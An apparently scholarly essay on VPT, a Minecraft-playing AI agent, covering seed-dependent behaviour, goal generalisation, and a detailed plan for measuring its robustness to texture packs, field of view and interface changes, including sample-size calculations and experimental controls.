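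D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a misleading cue improves performance in training. In one such case, a network that diagnosed skin cancer relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Retraining such a network should reproduce the fault, because the marks help it every time. With underspecification, retraining can change or remove the fault.

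*MultiSTEVE-1s* provides evidence that villager killing depends on such details. It fine-tuned 140 versions of VPT to follow instructions, using the same settings but controlled differences in randomness. The versions were similarly capable at familiar tasks, but in one test, one version killed villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50%. Some versions that initially differed only in the last binary digit of a single weight ended up acting almost as differently from one another as versions with entirely different random starts.

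Some of the gap between the extremes could be luck, depending on how many episodes each version played. If all 140 versions had a true rate of 20% and played 20 episodes each, the observed rates would probably range from zero to about 45%. With 100 episodes each, the range would narrow to about 10% to 30%.

The original 30% figure therefore describes one set of weights. Jucys and colleagues acknowledge this by comparing themselves to a behavioural biology lab with a single rat. If OpenAI had retrained VPT with another seed, the new agent might have played just as well and left villagers alone.

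### Do such agents have lasting goals?

An agent's preferences can be consistent even in situations that its training never covered. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach one object, or one object and then another. They offered each agent all 276 pairings of 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. They then gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the agent's choices as

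$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairings correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the rest. The agent also kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second, even when the new target shared no features with the old one. VPT might similarly keep preferences learned from human video after it is trained with rewards.

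Shape usually mattered more than colour to Brown and Young's agents, but Langosco and colleagues found the opposite, so there is evidently no general rule about which cue an agent will follow. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so any single agent's preferences might change with retraining.

An agent can have consistent preferences without having a single goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines an agent trained by Langosco and colleagues to find cheese that was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the same agent went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others.

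VPT's behaviour persists across places. *GROOT* (2023), which compares VPT with the video-instructed agent GROOT, reports that VPT's diamond-mining version first looks for trees wherever it starts. This could be a fixed opening routine, but VPT's usual response to being given logs suggests something more flexible. Neither observation shows whether the behaviour would persist if the textures changed.

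### What a new texture could reveal

If VPT wandered aimlessly under a new resource pack, its competence would clearly depend on the old textures, but the wandering wouldn't show what it had been pursuing. It might still have a goal that it can't act on, just as people who can't find a light switch in the dark still want the light on. Or it might never have had a goal, only a set of reactions to images. The second possibility is more plausible for VPT than for a person, because nothing in VPT's design stores a goal separately from its responses to images. A tester could check what remained by giving the agent logs with familiar icons. If it still made tools, the collapse would reflect a failure to find trees rather than the loss of everything it had been working towards.

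Competent pursuit of the wrong object would be evidence of a goal based on appearance. Suppose a texture pack made stone pillars look like tree trunks, and VPT sought out the pillars while ignoring the real trees. VPT might still want wood and have mistaken the pillars for trees, but then we would expect it to stop once it found that they gave no wood. If it kept attacking pillars while its inventory remained visibly empty, mistaken identity would be a less convincing explanation, though an agent that had never learned to correct such mistakes might do the same.

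In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object more broadly that nobody can measure an agent's goal-directedness objectively, only how well a particular model of the agent fits its behaviour. For example, a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its behaviour fits all three. Similarly, the goals "wood" and "brown things under leaves" both fit almost everything VPT does in ordinary Minecraft.

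Experiments can still rule out some descriptions. Langosco and colleagues tested whether their CoinRun agent was heading right or heading for the wall at the end of the level by making the wall passable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "heading right", though other descriptions may fit equally well.

If an agent kept pursuing the right object under many texture packs, that would suggest its goal is more abstract than a particular colour or pattern. The main objection is that the packs might all have preserved the cue the agent was using. The maze agents that chose a green line seemed to be following shape, but the colour channels turned out to explain many of their choices. VPT might likewise chop oddly coloured trees and attack a villager because each is a column under leaves. Changing colour, pattern, shape and surroundings separately would rule out more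 of these cues.

Even an agent that passed all those tests might be pursuing trees rather than wood. There would be better evidence that it was pursuing wood if it tried an unfamiliar block, got logs from it and went back for more, or if it stopped hitting tree-like objects that gave it nothing. VPT's memory is short, so a policy with a longer memory would suit this test better.

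## How could visual robustness be measured?

VPT's weights are public and resource packs are free, so a small team could test most of the predictions above. It would run a released policy from the same starting points in the same worlds, changing one display setting at a time. Small steps are better than one big change because they show how much the policy can tolerate, and because a steady decline over several steps is less likely to be chance than one bad result.

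Field of view is easy to vary in steps, for instance 50, 60, 70, 90 and 110 degrees. Resource packs have no slider, but a short script could make one by blending each default texture $T_0$ with its replacement $T_1$, pixel by pixel:

$$T_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,T_0 + \lambda\,T_1, \qquad \lambda = 0,\ 0.25,\ 0.5,\ 0.75,\ 1.$$

This works if both textures are the same size. Changing the interface size needs more care because a 640×360 window probably has room only for size 1. In a 1280×720 window, size 2 gives menus the same proportions as OpenAI's, while sizes 1 and 3 make them smaller and larger. The tester would have to measure VPT's ordinary performance again in the bigger window because the cursor may move differently there.

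### Which simulators can change the game's appearance?

MineRL, the platform OpenAI's test game is built on, is the natural choice for measuring visual robustness. The VPT models require MineRL 1.0, which runs Minecraft 1.16.5. MineRL's general documentation doesn't mention display settings, but OpenAI chose a brightness, field of view and interface size for its test game, so the code that starts the game must set all three.

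According to its *Simulator* documentation, MineStudio builds on MineRL. It is convenient because its *Getting Started* guide includes code for loading the diamond-mining VPT policy. A third simulator, CraftGround, has the best documented support for changes in appearance. Its *Initial Environment Configuration* lists settings for a resource pack and field of view.

| | MineRL 1.0 | MineStudio | CraftGround |
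|---|---|---|---|
| Running VPT | Supported | Supported, with a loader | Similar controls, but needs adapting |
| Resource pack | No documented option | No documented option | Loads a zip file |
| Field of view | Set in OpenAI's test game | No documented option | Adjustable |
| Brightness | Set in OpenAI's test game | No documented option, but can edit images | No documented option |
| Interface size | Set in OpenAI's test game | No documented option | No documented option |

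A tester could probably load a new texture pack in MineRL 1.0 by editing the game's own options file, although the documentation doesn't list an option for this. The 2019 MineRL competition used new texture packs with an earlier version of the platform.

MineStudio also lets users alter each image after the game has drawn it. They can darken, tint or crop the picture this way, but they can't give stone a new texture without changing everything else. The MineStudio documentation warns that when a user combines several image-editing functions, the software may call the wrong ones. The picture could then reach the policy unaltered, and VPT would wrongly appear perfectly robust.

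VPT wasn't made for CraftGround, which is a drawback. Adapting it may take little work, since CraftGround's *Action Space* documentation describes a mode with controls similar to MineRL 1.0's. But CraftGround appears to run a newer version of Minecraft, and since 1.16.5 Mojang has redrawn most of the ores and moved diamonds deeper underground, so VPT might do worse there even without a texture pack. The same problems apply to MCio, a modification that lets programs control Minecraft 1.21.3. According to MCio's *Changelog*, a change in May 2025 made its camera movements as fine as MineRL's.

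It would be wrong to mix simulators within one comparison, since a difference between them could pass for an effect of the textures.

### Redrawing the same moments

The less demanding of two useful measurements compares what the policy would do at the same moment under two appearances. *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (2020) provides a precedent in simulated robotics. It introduces DMC Remastered, which can render one recorded sequence of states in millions of styles, with different floors, backgrounds, lighting and camera positions.

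A tester could record VPT's actions while it plays with ordinary textures, then restart the same world with a new texture pack and replay those actions. VPT receives the frames from the replay but does not control the player. Creatures move partly at random, which can make the replay diverge from the original run, so the tester should compare the player's position and inventory at every step and discard everything after the first mismatch.

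At each step $t$, the difference between the policy's two sets of action probabilities is

$$d_t = \tfrac12 \sum_a \Big|\,\pi\big(a \mid f(s_1),\dots,f(s_t)\big) - \pi\big(a \mid f'(s_1),\dots,f'(s_t)\big)\Big|.$$

The value of $d_t$ is 0 if the new appearance makes no difference and 1 if the policy would never choose the same action under both appearances. Calculating it separately for attacking, turning and opening the inventory helps, because an average over everything could hide a large change in one of them. Jucys and colleagues also used differences in log probability, which pick up changes in unlikely actions. For example, a rise in an action's probability from 0.01% to 0.1% hardly affects $d_t$ but makes the action ten times as likely.

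The measurement has almost no random noise. Jucys and colleagues found that VPT's probabilities stayed the same when they showed it the same frames again, so the tester needs many different moments but few repeats of each. If a full episode takes 15 minutes of processor time, testing 100 stretches of 1,000 frames would take about two hours per appearance.

A field-of-view test works the same way, because a tree 20° to the right still requires a 20° turn. The method doesn't work for interface size, because the correct mouse movements change with the size, so even a perfectly adapted policy would get a large $d_t$. The agent's use of menus therefore has to be judged by whether it crafts the target item.

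### Playing full episodes

Redrawn moments can't show whether a difference matters. Suppose a new pack causes one extra mistake in every 10,000 steps, in ten-minute episodes of 12,000 steps. If the agent recovers from each mistake within a second, it loses about 24 steps per episode. If it never recovers, say because it has fallen into lava, the average loss is

$$12{,}000 - \frac{1-(1-0.0001)^{12{,}000}}{0.0001} \approx 5{,}000 \text{ steps},$$

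or more than 40% of the episode. The change in action probabilities could be identical in both cases.

Large differences can be harmless too. Jucys and colleagues cite earlier work on VPT in which switching off one attention head noticeably changed the scores for attacking, but not whether the agent completed its task. The recordings also come only from a game that VPT played with familiar textures. With a new texture pack, the agent may stray into places the recordings don't contain, such as the bottom of a hole it wouldn't normally dig.

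So the tester also has to let VPT play under each appearance and count what it achieves along the way, not just whether it gets the final item. An agent that can't recognise trees and one that can't find the crafting grid would both end with no pickaxe, but only the second would have collected logs. CraftJarvis documents that MineStudio returns running totals of the blocks an agent has mined and the items it has crafted, separately from the picture. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for Minecraft agents that builds on MineRL, also determines success from the game's records, regardless of what the agent can see.

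Each later step needs to be tested from its own starting point. If only a few agents reach iron under a new texture pack, they will tend to be the ones that started in easy worlds, which will inflate their success rate on the steps that follow. MineStudio can place the player at fixed coordinates with chosen items, so a tester could start every agent near the same iron ore with a stone pickaxe.

### How many episodes would it take?

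The answer depends on how large an effect the tester wants to detect. Let $p_1$ be the success rate with the ordinary appearance and $p_2$ the rate with the altered one. A common approximation for the number of episodes needed in each condition is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that if the new appearance had no effect, the test would wrongly report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a real change of this size. For a fall from 80% to 70%,

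$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.16+0.21)}{0.10^2} \approx 290.$$

As a check, the formula gives about 353 for telling 60% from 70%, which is close to the figure of about 356 in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics.

The table applies the formula to VPT's approximate success rates, at 15 processor minutes an episode. The altered rates are hypothetical.

| Milestone | Ordinary rate | Altered rate | Episodes per condition | CPU hours for both |
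|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | 80% | 70% | 290 | 150 |
| Iron pickaxe | 80% | 40% | 20 | 10 |
| Diamond | 20% | 10% | 200 | 100 |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2% | 1% | 2,300 | 1,160 |

Early subtasks are a better measure than the diamond pickaxe, even though VPT was trained to make one. Detecting a halving of the success rate takes roughly 2,300 episodes per condition for the diamond pickaxe and 20 for the iron pickaxe. Early subtasks also take less time. In one episode that Jucys and colleagues illustrate, VPT went from chopping a tree to making a stone pickaxe within 1,000 frames, or 50 seconds. Two-minute episodes would cover those steps and cut the total episode time from 150 hours to about 30.

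The full version would test four settings at four altered levels each, plus one shared baseline, for a total of 17 conditions. At 290 full episodes per condition, this would take about 1,230 CPU hours, hardly more than a single comparison of diamond pickaxes. Because 16 comparisons with the baseline are more likely to produce a false alarm than one, the tester should name the main measure in advance and use a stricter threshold for the rest.

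Testing the agent in the same worlds under both conditions could reduce the number of runs needed. That number would then depend on how often the two runs in a pair end differently. If that happened in 20% of pairs, about 155 pairs would be enough to detect a fall in success rate from 80% to 70%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives 57 pairs for a gap of 20 points between two robot policies. But two runs of VPT from the same spot soon diverge, so pairing might save far fewer runs. A pilot with a few dozen worlds would show how much pairing helps.

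Stopping early can also reduce the number of trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a test that adjusts the number of trials to the difficulty of the comparison while controlling false alarms. *Physical AI* reports savings of up to 32% from such a test. Checking an ordinary test every few episodes and stopping when the result looks significant would produce far too many false alarms. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compares policies by graded progress instead of success or failure, which would suit a task with this many steps.

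With any of these methods, results from one resource pack can't represent all packs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that the relevant sample size for claims about unseen objects is the number of objects tested, not the number of trials. Running ten episodes with each of 30 packs would therefore give much more information about resource packs in general than running 300 episodes with one pack, which would give a good estimate for that pack alone.

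### Controls

The simplest control is a pack that contains only the default textures. If VPT does worse with it, the cause is something about loading packs, perhaps a slower frame rate or a setting that changed at the same time.

Human players can show whether the image still contains the information needed to play after a texture pack changes it. MineStudio lets a person play in the same simulator as the agent and hand control to it with a key press. The comparison is fair only if people see the small image that VPT receives, enlarged to a comfortable size. If they play well from that image, the texture pack hasn't destroyed the information. If they fail, it may have, but the small image is hard to play from even with ordinary textures, so they should also try it with those.

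If **brief fine-tuning** on an hour or two of recordings with the new pack restores VPT's play in worlds it hasn't seen, most of its skill must have survived the change. MineStudio's guide has a worked example of fine-tuning VPT on contractor recordings, but they show the default textures, so someone would have to make new recordings. Alternatively, a tester could use the redrawn moments to train the network to give the same action probabilities for each new picture as the original network gives for the old one. Either way, a second copy of VPT needs the same amount of fine-tuning with ordinary textures for comparison, because fine-tuning can improve play even without a texture change, as it did with the house-building recordings.

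**Several training seeds** would show whether a result comes from the training method or is specific to one network. This control is the hardest to run properly because VPT's original training was so expensive. Ten new versions of STEVE-1 would cost about $600 at the price of the original fine-tuning, but they would all inherit VPT's image stage and might share its weaknesses. Agreement among them would therefore be weaker evidence about the training method than agreement among ten policies trained from scratch.

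A texture-swapping pack tests whether the agent follows appearance or function. The tester could draw oak logs as stone and stone as oak logs, then start VPT midway between a real tree and a stone pillar of the same shape, swapping their sides between runs. The tester would record which one the agent attacks first and whether it later switches to the other. Stone takes seven and a half seconds to punch through, more than twice as long as a log, and yields nothing without a pickaxe. An agent that keeps attacking the pillars, which look like wood, is at least following appearance.

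### Reading the results

The controls matter most when VPT does badly, since several quite different problems would produce the same low score.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Action probabilities and success rates barely change | VPT tolerates this appearance |
| Probabilities change, but success rates don't | VPT corrects its mistakes, or the affected actions don't matter |
| Probabilities barely change, but success rates fall | Small differences compound, or VPT fails in situations missing from the recordings |
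| Success falls even with the default textures repackaged | The test setup is at fault |
| VPT and people both fail with the new small image, but people manage with the ordinary one | The new appearance hides information the task needs |
| People succeed, VPT fails, and brief fine-tuning restores its play | VPT kept its skills but misreads the new picture |
| People succeed, VPT fails, and brief fine-tuning doesn't help | The damage goes deeper, or the fine-tuning was too short |
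| Logs stay common, but crafted items become rare | VPT has trouble with menus or icons, not with trees |
| Some training seeds cope and others don't | Training leaves robustness to chance |
| With swapped textures, VPT skilfully attacks the lookalikes | VPT follows appearance, at least until something corrects it |
| With swapped textures, VPT attacks the real trees | VPT relies on a cue the swap left alone, such as leaves |
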